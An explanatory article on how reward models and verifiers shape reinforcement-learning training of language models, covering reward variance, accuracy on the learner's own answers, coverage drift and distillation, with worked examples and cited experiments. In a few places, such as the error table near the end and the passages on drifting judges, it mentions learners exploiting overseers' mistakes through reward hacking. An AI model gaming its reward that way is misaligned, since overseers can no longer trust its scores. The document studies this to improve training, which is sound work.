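| Learner's probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| True reward | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Overseer A | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Overseer B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

A ranks all six pairs correctly. B ranks four correctly but wrongly puts answer 1 above answer 2 and answer 3 above answer 4. However, B's variance is 0.079, while A's is 0.000065, about 1,200 times smaller.

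Training changes the logit of an answer y at the rate π(y)(r(y) − r̄). Each unit of change in that logit changes the average true reward by π(y)(g(y) − ḡ), where g is the true reward. The average true reward therefore rises at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[g]}{dt}=\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,\big(g(y)-\bar g\big)\big(r(y)-\bar r\big).$$

On the first step this gives 0.00039 for A and 0.00585 for B, so B, the less accurate overseer, raises the true reward about 15 times as fast. Most of B's lead comes from making answer 3 more likely and answer 1 less likely. Its mistake about answer 2 cancels less than a quarter of the gain from those two changes, and its mistake about answer 4 hardly matters yet because the learner writes answer 4 only 1% of the time.

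Without a KL penalty, B's lead over A is temporary, so which overseer is better depends on when training stops. Long training on B's scores leads the learner to settle on answer 3, which has a true reward of 0.6, while long training on A's scores leads it to settle on answer 4, whose true reward is 1.0.

With a KL penalty, a narrow range of scores can also lower the final result. The best learner under the penalised objective gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/λ). If λ is 0.05 and the scores stay as they are in the table, the best learner under A has an average true reward of 0.37, barely above the initial 0.34, however long training lasts. A's scores differ by at most 0.03, which is too little to outweigh the penalty for moving far from the reference model. Under B, the best learner's average true reward is 0.60.

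### The experiments with Pythia

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used ArmoRM, a high-quality reward model, as a stand-in for the ground truth, and trained five reward models on preference pairs labelled by it. The answers in the pairs came from the learner itself for a varying share of the prompts, and from UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers by other models, for the rest.

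They also built a perfect ranker by shrinking ArmoRM's scores a thousandfold on half of the training prompts. This overseer gives almost no signal on those prompts and is as informative as the ground truth on the rest. The table gives the variance of each overseer's scores and its accuracy on two kinds of answer.

| Overseer | Reward variance | Accuracy on the learner's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
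|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% learner pairs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Perfect ranker, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The learner trained with RLOO, using two samples per prompt. RLOO is similar to GRPO, but it compares each score with the average of the other samples' scores and does not divide by the standard deviation. The true reward rose much more slowly with the perfect ranker than with less accurate reward models. Some of these imperfect models at first raised the true reward more than the ground truth did, but their gains levelled off sooner and could turn into losses. With accurate overseers, the learner also reached any given level of true reward while moving less from the original model.

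After one epoch, which covered half of the training prompts, the learner's true improvement had a correlation of 0.834 with the variance of an overseer's scores and −0.283 with the overseer's accuracy on the learner's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.940. This fits the formula for the true reward, where a score helps only if it lies far from the mean and on the same side of it as the truth.

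These figures come from only six overseers, so 0.834 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.98. The negative figure for accuracy also comes in large part from the artificial perfect ranker. Among the five trained reward models, variance and accuracy on the learner's answers rise together, so they can't be used to tell which of the two matters. Four other sets of runs with a smaller learner, Pythia-1B, gave weaker results. The columns show each measure's correlation with true improvement.

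| Experiment | Variance | Accuracy on the learner's answers | Variance and accuracy combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.834 | −0.283 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.409 | 0.290 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, other method of scaling scores | 0.279 | 0.416 | 0.808 |
| Pythia-1B, other ground truth model | 0.391 | 0.264 | 0.732 |
| Pythia-1B, first tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.259 | 0.050 | 0.286 |

In the last experiment, the five trained reward models had almost the same variance, between 0.685 and 0.755, so variance could explain little of the difference in their results. Across all five experiments, variance predicted the rise in the overseer's own score (correlations from 0.66 to 0.98) much better than it predicted true improvement. Variance therefore reliably indicates how fast the learner will raise the overseer's score, but predicting true improvement also requires knowing the overseer's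 accuracy.

Multiplying all the scores by a large number does not fix low variance. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that it did not change the pattern. With only a few samples, the estimated gradient on a low-variance prompt may be mostly noise, and multiplication magnifies the noise as much as the signal. Razin and colleagues suggest training reward models to leave a larger margin between good and bad answers, but they did not test this.

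### One overseer, several learners

Because the variance is an average over the learner's answers, the same overseer can have a high variance for one learner and a low one for another. Razin and colleagues prove a third theorem about this, again for tabular learners. Suppose there are two excellent answers and two overseers, each of which gives a high score to a different one of these answers and the same low score to everything else. One learner sometimes writes the first answer and almost never the second, and another learner does the reverse. Both start with the same average true reward. Each overseer quickly teaches the learner that sometimes writes the answer it scores highly, but can take arbitrarily long to teach the other. This is one possible reason why Malik and colleagues' Llama-based reward models taught Tulu learners so badly, although their study did not measure reward variance.

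Razin and colleagues tested this on real models by training six learners with each of four public reward models. The table shows the gain in true reward, with the reward variance in brackets. The last three rows show some of the runs repeated with GRPO instead of RLOO.

| Learner and method | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | Tulu 2 reward model, 8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, RLOO | 0.176 (0.41) | 0.148 (0.53) | 0.173 (0.54) | 0.108 (0.55) |
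| Llama 3.2 1B, RLOO | 0.280 (0.50) | 0.278 (0.56) | 0.320 (0.60) | 0.274 (0.64) |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, RLOO | 0.105 (0.26) | 0.124 (0.32) | 0.097 (0.30) | 0.101 (0.34) |
| Pythia 2.8B, RLOO | 0.140 (0.42) | 0.167 (0.52) | 0.131 (0.53) | 0.094 (0.54) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, RLOO | 0.248 (0.40) | 0.272 (0.45) | 0.248 (0.47) | 0.243 (0.55) |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, RLOO | 0.096 (0.25) | 0.099 (0.30) | 0.091 (0.28) | 0.094 (0.32) |
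| Pythia 1B, GRPO | 0.131 (0.41) | 0.067 (0.53) | 0.101 (0.54) | 0.080 (0.55) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GRPO | 0.290 (0.50) | 0.281 (0.56) | 0.274 (0.60) | 0.279 (0.64) |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, GRPO | 0.150 (0.26) | 0.159 (0.32) | 0.139 (0.30) | 0.140 (0.34) |

Under RLOO, each of the three 1B learners did best with a different reward model, as the theorem allows. The evidence is weaker for the three larger learners, which all did best with GRM-Llama-3.2-3B. That reward model also had the highest *RewardBench* score of the four, 90.9, so a developer who chose by that score would have picked the best teacher for four of the six learners.

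RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every learner, so a developer who selected for variance alone would have picked it every time. It also had the lowest accuracy on the learners' answers, between 0.64 and 0.68. Its own score rose fastest during training, but it was never the best teacher.

### Standardising the scores for each prompt

GRPO divides the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation, which corrects the narrow spacing in the worked example. The initial rate of improvement becomes about 0.049 with A, the perfect ranker, and 0.021 with B, the inaccurate one. The learner now improves more than twice as fast with A, which also leads to the better final answer.

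The effect is strongest with two samples per prompt. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that standardisation then keeps only the sign of the difference between the scores, so a pair scored 0.50 and 0.51 gets the same advantages as a pair scored 0 and 1. All perfect rankers therefore give the learner identical updates. An overseer affects the updates only by which answer in each pair it ranks first, so the main thing to check is its accuracy on the learner's own answers. With larger groups, the relative spacing of the scores also affects the updates, but their overall scale still does not.

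This limits how far the Pythia result carries over to GRPO. Razin and colleagues also used two samples per prompt for GRPO, but they tested only the four public reward models, not the shrunken perfect ranker. By the arithmetic above, GRPO with that ranker should work almost exactly as well as GRPO with the ground truth. In their GRPO runs, higher variance was not associated with larger true gains. Pythia 1B gained most from the reward model with the lowest variance, and for Llama 3.2 1B the four results were too close to separate. RM-Gemma-2B's own score still rose most, but partly because the same change in the learner's behaviour earns more points from an overseer whose scores are further apart.

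Standardisation does not solve the problem when all the scores tie, because every advantage is then zero. Near-ties can also produce very small advantages, because implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. If the standard deviation is no larger than the constant, the advantages shrink to half their normal size or less.

The problem also remains when the training method uses one scale for many prompts. RLOO does not divide scores by a standard deviation, and some versions of GRPO divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. A prompt with closely spaced scores then keeps its small share of the update. Training with Razin and colleagues' perfect ranker was slow for this reason. They scaled each overseer's scores once for all prompts, so the scores on half the prompts were still spaced a thousand times too closely.

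Noise is the most awkward case, because dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies random error along with real differences. Suppose each score in the worked example has a fresh random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. This error makes up 86% of the variance in overseer A's scores, but only 0.5% in B's. After standardisation, A's initial rate of improvement falls from 0.049 to about 0.018 while B's stays near 0.021, so B, the inaccurate overseer, is ahead again.

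*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes the extreme version. If seven of eight answers tie and the eighth scores slightly higher, the eighth gets the same advantage as the only correct answer in a group would. When the gap is no larger than the error in the scores, chance decides which answer gets that advantage. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation instead of the group's keeps such an update small.

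*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a learned reward model, whose scores are often noisy and close together. Removing the division by the standard deviation raised the learner's win rate from 57.0% to 61.2% on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares answers to general instructions. On creative writing prompts, the score rose from 61.1 to 68.1, although the error margins were about four points. The division made little difference in mathematics with an exact checker.

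Other work on exact checkers agrees. Khatri and colleagues found no clear effect, and neither did *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), in short runs with a 1-billion-parameter learner on school mathematics. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that the division should stay because it gives each prompt a suitable step size. A developer using an exact checker can reasonably keep it. A developer using a learned reward model or a rubric judge needs to compare the spread of the scores with their noise. If a judge's verdicts vary from one call to the next, the developer can estimate that noise by scoring the same answers twice. If the two scores for one answer differ about as much as the scores for two different answers, standardisation will mostly amplify noise.

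### Exact checkers and unanimous groups

An exact answer checker gives only 0 or 1, so the gap between its two scores is fixed. If the learner solves a problem with probability p, the variance of a correct checker's scores is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5 and falls towards zero as the problem becomes very easy or very hard for this learner. How well the scores separate the learner's answers therefore depends on the choice of prompts rather than the choice of checker.

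Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out what one group of samples contributes. If k of G answers are correct, the GRPO update for that prompt is exactly

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar s_+-\bar s_-\big),$$

where s̄₊ is the average direction in parameter space that makes the correct answers more likely, and s̄₋ the same for the wrong ones. The factor in front is the standard deviation of the marks. It is 0.5 when four of eight answers are correct, 0.33 when one is, and zero when all or none are. A lone success gets a large advantage, as noted earlier, but the update for its prompt as a whole is still only two thirds of the update for an evenly split group. Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division, squares the factor, which reduces the lone success to 44% of the even split. In a simulation with 6,000 prompts, Bay and Yearick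 found that GRPO improved the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled on them.

Neither version can learn from a unanimous group. The chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers is

$$1-p^{G}-(1-p)^{G}.$$

| Learner's success rate | Chance of a mixed group, 8 samples | 16 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 5% or 95% | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 10% or 90% | 57% | 81% | over 99% |
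| 50% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

Bay and Yearick calculate that all eight answers would get the same score in 44% of groups on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates. Gupta and Joshi also note that such groups are common even when the checker makes no mistakes. So a perfectly accurate checker can leave almost half of the graded groups with no effect on the learner.

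Larger groups help most on hard and easy problems. To come within 5% of the update that an unlimited number of samples would give on average, a group needs 11 answers if the learner succeeds half the time, and 69 if it succeeds 5% of the time. Small groups also distort the advantage. If a learner succeeds 1% of the time, a correct answer's true advantage is 0.99 before dividing by the standard deviation. In a group of one correct and one wrong answer, the average mark is 0.5, so the correct answer's estimated advantage is 0.5. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this error but does not remove it.

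### Filtering groups and choosing prompts

The filter in *DAPO*, described earlier, keeps unanimous groups out of the batch but gets no signal from them. It also requires extra sampling. At a success rate of 1%, only about one in 13 groups of eight answers is mixed, so each usable group takes roughly 100 graded answers to find. If the learner never solves a problem, more sampling won't produce a mixed group.

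A stricter filter also drops groups that are nearly unanimous. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained language models as agents that act over several turns, mostly in puzzles and simple games. They sorted the prompts by reward variance and measured the gradient from each part of the training objective. The gradient from the reward grew with the variance, while the gradients from the KL penalty and from a term that encourages varied output stayed about the same across prompts. These two terms therefore dominate the update on low-variance prompts and push the learner in directions unrelated to the task.

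Their remedy is to rank the prompts in each batch by variance and keep the highest-ranked ones until they account for a set share of the total variance, such as 90%. With PPO and a 3-billion-parameter learner, this raised the average peak success rate on four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5%. Most of the gain came from Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, where success rose from 12.9% to 28.9%. With GRPO, the filter raised success by 9 points on Sokoban but lowered it by 3 on FrozenLake, a game in which the agent must cross slippery ice. In a separate test on Sokoban, each round of training also took 26% to 41% less time because fewer groups went into the update.

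In another experiment they divided the prompts into quarters by variance and trained a separate learner on each. Performance fell steadily from the highest-variance quarter to the lowest. This is better evidence for the effect of variance than a correlation across overseers, because all four learners had the same reward function and only the prompts differed.

But the filter works only if the variance reflects differences between good and bad answers. FrozenLake can move the agent at random, so the same choice sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. When Wang, Gui and colleagues raised this randomness to 80% or more, the advantage of filtering disappeared. An overseer that makes random errors can cause the same problem, because the prompts it scores most erratically can look the most informative.

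Before training, a developer can also sample answers from the learner and favour problems that it solves some of the time. The developer needs to repeat this selection during training, because after a few hundred updates the learner may always solve a problem that it solved half the time at the start. Selection also leaves out the hardest problems. The learner needs another source of signal for those, such as demonstrations (as in the 2023 experiments on vanishing gradients) or partial credit for partly correct answers.

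### Errors that every sample repeats

Partial credit does not guarantee a spread of scores either. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, built 1,877 synthetic tasks in which the learner, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, must diagnose why a training job has failed. A program recomputes the right answer and awards marks for each part, so the overseer's accuracy was not in doubt.

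Training the learner to imitate 1,200 correct answers raised its average score on the hard tasks from 30.9 to 82.8 out of 100, which left 17.2 points of room to improve. Sagtani and Garg then added 60 steps of GRPO with groups of eight. This raised the score by 0.22 points on the two main kinds of hard task (95% interval −0.06 to 0.51) and by 0.33 points on tasks with unfamiliar wording and settings (95% interval 0.02 to 0.68).

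They looked for the reason in the learner's remaining errors. After imitation, the learner still lost marks on 160 hard tasks. On 95 of these, three separate samples received identical scores. The learner was making the same mistake each time, so GRPO had no score differences to learn from. Imitation had removed most of the errors that varied between samples and left the consistent ones.

Sagtani and Garg present this explanation as a hypothesis, and their results give reason for caution. When they ran the same 60 steps of GRPO on the original model, without imitation first, its score on the hard tasks rose by only 1.6 points of a possible 69. The short run and low learning rate may therefore explain much of the small effect. They also counted identical scores in groups of three at evaluation, whereas training used groups of eight and more varied sampling. Some of the tasks with identical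 scores at evaluation would therefore have produced mixed scores in training. Recording the share of groups with identical scores during training would test the explanation directly, and it requires no extra scoring because the overseer has already scored every answer.

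## Checking the overseer on what the learner actually writes

Coverage is how reliable the overseer is on the answers the learner produces during training. The overseer grades only those answers, and every update changes what the learner writes. Scoring a sample of the learner's answers before training shows how the overseer grades them at the start, but not how it will grade later ones. A benchmark shows less, because most of its answers come from other models.

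An overseer's accuracy is always an average over some model's answers. Let c(y) be 1 if the overseer judges answer y correctly and 0 if it does not. Its accuracy on a learner π is then

$$\mathrm{acc}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[c(y)].$$

Training changes π, so the overseer's accuracy can fall even if the overseer itself, c, stays the same. Suppose an overseer judges 95% of short solutions correctly but only 50% of long ones. If the learner writes short solutions 90% of the time, the overseer's accuracy is 90.5%. If training leads the learner to write long solutions 80% of the time, accuracy drops to 59%. Reinforcement learning makes such drops more likely because it moves the learner towards high-scoring answers, including those the overseer overrates.

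### Measuring accuracy on the learner's answers

To measure coverage, a developer samples answers from the learner at several points in training, gets trusted labels for them, and compares the overseer's verdicts with the labels. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both of an overseer's error rates on the learner's own outputs at the start and end of training, but nearly all the error rates in their survey come from fixed sets of answers.

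A sample of 400 labelled pairs is enough to measure an accuracy of 80% with a margin of error of about four percentage points. Later checks need larger samples because wrong answers become rarer as the learner improves. If only 40 of 400 answers are wrong, the margin of error for the share of wrong answers that the overseer rejects can be as high as about 15 points.

A developer should not compare an overseer's accuracy on the learner's answers directly with its benchmark score, because two answers by the same learner are often similar in quality and therefore hard to rank. Most of the reward models in Razin and colleagues' study ranked pairs of answers by the same learner less accurately than pairs by other models. A developer should instead compare different overseers on the same learner's answers, or compare one overseer's accuracy on the learner's early and late answers.

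### Retraining the reward model as the learner moves

Developers usually train a reward model once, on comparisons of the starting model's answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that unlimited comparisons of this kind would not solve the coverage problem. A reward model that cannot represent human preferences perfectly gives up accuracy on other answers to fit the ones it trains on. The best fit for the starting model's answers is therefore generally not the best fit for those written later in training.

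Ackermann and colleagues illustrate this with a toy example in which the learner picks points in a square instead of writing text. The true reward is a bumpy surface over that square, and the reward model is a neural network with only four hidden units, too small to capture the whole surface. At first the learner's points lie around the centre, and the reward model ranks them well. As the learner moves away, the reward model's accuracy on the learner's current points falls quickly, and the true reward rises for a while and then falls. When they retrained the reward model after every 200,000 samples, the learner came close to the best possible reward in three rounds.

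The retraining uses no new answers or labels. It works as follows:

1. Train a reward model on labelled pairs from the starting model, as usual.
2. Train the learner on its scores for a while (100,000 samples in the language-model experiments).
3. For each stored pair, compute how much more likely the current learner is to write those two answers than the starting model was.
4. Train a new reward model on the same pairs, multiplying each pair's contribution by that ratio.
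5. Continue training the learner with the new reward model. Measure the KL penalty from the current learner instead of the starting model, and reset the optimiser and PPO's estimate of the average reward.
6. Repeat from step 3.

The ratio in step 3 is the importance weight. If π₁ is the starting model, π the current learner, and y⁺ and y⁻ the preferred and rejected answers, it is

$$w=\frac{\pi(y^+|x)\,\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_1(y^+|x)\,\pi_1(y^-|x)}.$$

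A pair gets a weight of 1.5 if the learner has become three times as likely to write one answer and half as likely to write the other. Training the new reward model therefore puts the most weight on the stored answers closest to what the learner writes now.

Ackermann and colleagues tested the method on forum-post summaries and short chatbot answers. They used an 8-billion-parameter reward model instead of people to label the pairs and judge the results. The table shows how often the learner's answers beat the reference answers.

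| Task and learner | No retraining | Retrained once | Retrained twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

With GPT-4.1 nano as labeller and judge, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. Only the first row of the table averages several runs, but the change is in the same direction in every row.

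It is less clear that the better reward model caused the improvement. In a separate single run on summaries, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons and the full method won 71.7%. Keeping the original reward model and changing only the reference point of the KL penalty achieved about two thirds of that gain, with a win rate of 67.5%. Evidently, the old reward model was still useful at that distance from the original reference point, and the original penalty had been limiting the learner's improvement.

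The weights were also nearly equal. A long answer's probability is the product of many token probabilities, so raw weights can differ enormously and let a few pairs dominate the fit. To prevent this, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into about 1.014. The toy example used raw weights, so it is better evidence for the correction itself than the language-model results are.

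### Verifiers and better-written mistakes

An overseer can also lose accuracy because the learner's mistakes become harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite a result from *Variation in Verification*, in which Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had each of 15 language models check answers by all 15, without an answer key. One verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of wrong mathematics answers by Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

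Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models more often make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves. Stronger models tend to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the solution looks sound.

Overall accuracy can hide this change. Suppose the verifier approves 95% of correct answers from both models, but approves 32% of the weaker model's wrong answers and 83% of the stronger model's. If the weaker model is right 40% of the time and the stronger one 80%, the verifier's accuracy is about 79% in both cases, because the stronger model gives it fewer wrong answers to misjudge. But a learner trains on the gap between the approval rates for right and wrong answers, which shrinks from 63 percentage points to 12.

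These were different models at a single moment, so the result does not prove that a verifier gets worse in the same way while one learner trains. Gupta and Joshi treat that as a hypothesis for checkers with an answer key, but they do report drift within training for other overseers. In one run that used the learner's own majority answer as the key, reward accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. When a weak judge graded answers against medical rubrics, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge.

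The choice of prompts can also cause drift. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers recognise correct answers less often on harder problems, partly because they work out their own solution for comparison and get it wrong. If a developer gives the learner harder problems as it improves, to keep its groups mixed, the verifier will reject correct answers more often.

### A practical case from Amazon

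*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage recipe for training an open model with 106 billion parameters. The last stage used a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. To choose the prompts for that stage, the researchers considered three public preference datasets and scored the stored answers in each.

| Dataset | Mean score, preferred answers | Mean score, rejected answers | Gap |
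|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 17.06 | 12.08 | 4.98 |
| HelpSteer3 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 6.65 |
| HH-RLHF | −4.23 | −8.41 | 4.18 |

Chang and colleagues chose HH-RLHF, although it had the smallest gap and HelpSteer3 looked best by that measure. When the learner wrote its own answers to HelpSteer3's broad and complex prompts, the reward model could not score them consistently. The reward rose slowly, and the learner got worse at scientific reasoning and at following instructions. Training on the unfiltered HH-RLHF set had also damaged coding and instruction following, so they dropped prompts with empty or degenerate stored answers and used the remaining 75,815. The learner's win rate on Arena-Hard v2, a test of open-ended answers, rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing.

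Chang and colleagues warn against ranking the datasets by these scores, which have no common zero point. Subtracting one stored answer's score from the other's removes that problem, but the gap still depends on how different the two answers are. Training uses only the dataset's prompts, not its stored answers, so the gap doesn't measure how well the reward model separates the learner's own answers.

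### One teacher, two sources of text

All these cases mix coverage with other differences. A cleaner test keeps the overseer fixed and changes only whose text it gives feedback on, and distillation comes close to this. In distillation a learner trains to match the word choices of another model, the teacher. In the older form, the teacher writes answers and the learner imitates them. In on-policy distillation, the learner writes the answers and the teacher grades each token. The usual reward for token yₜ is

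$$r_t=\log\pi_T(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t})-\log\pi(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t}),$$

where π_T is the teacher, π the learner and y₍<t₎ the text so far. Training makes the token more likely if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the learner does, and less likely if the teacher gives it a lower one.

*Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two forms on mathematics, using Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. On-policy distillation did better in every pairing tested. Its lead was 28.4 percentage points when the smallest model taught the largest, but less than one point when teacher and learner had started as the same model.

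Coverage explains only part of the large lead. The smallest teacher solved 39.8% of the test problems. When the 14-billion-parameter learner imitated that teacher's text for a single pass, its score fell by 32 points to near the teacher's level. When the same teacher graded the learner's own text instead, the learner reached 77.7%. Grading lets a strong learner keep its way of solving problems, which imitating a weaker teacher would replace with a worse one. Grading and imitation also used different training objectives.

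Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, tested the source of the training text separately from the objective. They used teachers with 8 billion parameters to train learners with 1 billion on medicine, science and arithmetic tasks, and tried two objectives on both teacher-written and learner-written text. Forward KL weights the disagreement between the two models by the teacher's token probabilities, and reverse KL weights it by the learner's. With the best settings, learners averaged 72% when trained on their own text and 73% when trained on the teacher's.

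The objective mattered more. Forward KL gave 71% to 73% whatever the text and learning rate, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%. This difference comes from their gradients. Under forward KL, the gradient on a token's logit is the difference between the two models' probabilities for that token, so its size cannot exceed 1. Under reverse KL, the gradient is weighted by the learner's probability. If that probability is near zero, the token gets almost no gradient, even when its probability under the teacher is high. If the token is likely under the learner but nearly impossible under the teacher, the gradient can be huge. Reverse KL therefore worked best on the learner's own text.

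Learner text did help on problems harder than those in training. Learners practised an arithmetic puzzle with three numbers, and those trained on their own text had 10% to 15% higher accuracy on a four-number version under both objectives. The advantage did not reliably last through further reinforcement learning. Learner text also gave the best result on longer mathematics solutions, though with only one run per setting. Coverage therefore seems to matter little when the teacher is capable and the tasks are short and familiar. It probably matters more as tasks get longer or harder, but the largest learners in these experiments had 1.5 billion parameters.

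The opposite test keeps the text on-policy and varies whether the teacher is right. In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave two learners two teachers each and trained them on either 7,000 problems that both teachers had solved or 7,000 that both had failed. The table shows the change in average score on six mathematics tests.

| Learner | Teacher | Both teachers right | Both teachers wrong |
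|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | JustRL 1.5B | +4.4 | +6.1 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | R1-Distill 7B | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B, further trained on mathematics | +13.4 | +13.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 8B | +0.2 | +1.2 |

The learner's results depended heavily on which teacher it had, but hardly at all on whether that teacher could solve the training problems. A teacher's score on those problems is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness. This does not show that wrong feedback is harmless, because a teacher that reaches a wrong answer may still judge most individual steps well. Bao and colleagues found that a teacher's test score is also a poor guide. A 7-billion-parameter learner reached 77.5% with a teacher that scored 63.6%, but only 73.8% with a larger, partly trained teacher that scored 66.0%.

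Grading the learner's own text creates its own coverage problem, because the teacher must judge each token after an opening it would not have written. In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) had a 32-billion-parameter teacher finish solutions that a 1.5-billion-parameter learner had begun. The longer the learner's part, the less often the teacher reached the right answer. Some of this decline is expected because a longer opening is more likely to contain a mistake. But the teacher also became less confident about the next token than it was on its own text. When its probabilities are nearly even, they hardly distinguish good tokens from bad. Learners improved as the length limit rose from 3,000 to 9,000 tokens, levelled off at around 16,000 and got worse at 39,000.

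### Choosing a remedy

A developer who finds that the overseer no longer covers the learner's answers has four main options.

| Remedy | Main cost | Sign that it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the overseer on existing labels | Computation, and access to the starting model's probabilities | Accuracy on the learner's answers has fallen, but the labelled set still contains similar ones |
| Refresh the labels | New human or expert-model judgements in every round | The learner writes kinds of answer that the labelled set lacks |
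| Limit drift with a KL penalty | Slower or smaller improvement | The overseer's accuracy falls steadily as the learner moves from its starting point, and new labels are unaffordable |
| Stop early | Any later gains, plus trusted tests at several checkpoints | The trusted score has levelled off or fallen while the overseer's score still rises |

Retraining on old labels is the cheapest way to update a reward model, but it cannot add information about a kind of answer that nobody labelled. New labels can add that information, and some systems also retrain a critique model alongside the learner. Switching to a bigger overseer is less certain to help. On the hardest mathematics problems, Zhou and colleagues found that verification accuracy levelled off at around 65% however capable the verifier was. GPT-4o's advantage over a 7-billion-parameter verifier also shrank when strong models wrote the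 answers.

The KL penalty limits good changes as well as bad ones, as the rise from 59.6% to 67.5% in Ackermann and colleagues' test suggests. Before tightening it, a developer should check that the overseer's accuracy on the learner's answers falls as the learner moves away from its starting model.

Stopping training early works only with a measure of quality that is independent of the reward. In every experiment by Bao and colleagues where the learner's accuracy fell late in training, the reward from the teacher kept rising. Chang and colleagues ran their reward-model stage last, to shorten the time the learner spends on a reward it can exploit, and released the checkpoint from iteration 29. They scored answers to held-out prompts every five steps, but with the same reward model that supplied the training reward, so those scores alone could not have revealed the reward model's mistakes.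 Scores on separate tests of mathematics and instruction following, which could have shown damage elsewhere, changed by at most 1.3 points.

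## Sorting an overseer's errors by what they do to training

With trusted labels for a sample of the learner's answers, a developer can see which answers the overseer misjudged, as well as how many. An accuracy figure reflects only how many, even though one mistake may have no effect on the learner while another may slow its learning, teach it to cheat or even help it learn faster.

### Harmless, harmful and helpful errors

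Shang and colleagues sort errors using the earlier rule that the push on an answer is its probability times its advantage. An error has little effect if the mistaken score is still below the learner's average. If the average is 0.4 and the overseer scores a worthless answer 0.2 instead of 0, training still pushes the answer down. With exact gradients the average only rises during training, so the answer never starts to gain. The exception is an error that puts the best answer below the average, because training then suppresses that answer.

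An error on an improbable answer also has little effect, because the answer's low probability makes the resulting update small. Shang and colleagues prove that if an overseer errs only on sufficiently improbable answers, its learner stays close to one trained on the true reward. For this guarantee to hold, the answers' initial probability must be below a limit that shrinks exponentially as training gets longer.

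| Error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Wrong score that is still below the learner's average | Almost none, unless the answer is the best one |
| Wrong score for an answer the learner almost never writes | Almost none in a short run |
| Very low score for a mediocre answer the learner often writes | Can speed up learning |
| Middling score for a bad answer the learner often writes | Can stall learning |
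| Top score for a bad answer | Can cause reward hacking |

### How a correct score can stall training

The earlier example of bad, mediocre and excellent answers covered only the first update. A test case from Shang and colleagues shows what happens after that. A tabular learner chooses among one excellent answer, one mediocre answer and three bad ones. One overseer scores all five correctly. The other makes one mistake, scoring the mediocre answer as low as the bad ones.

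| | Excellent answer | Mediocre answer | Each bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Correct score | 1 | 0.8 | −1 |
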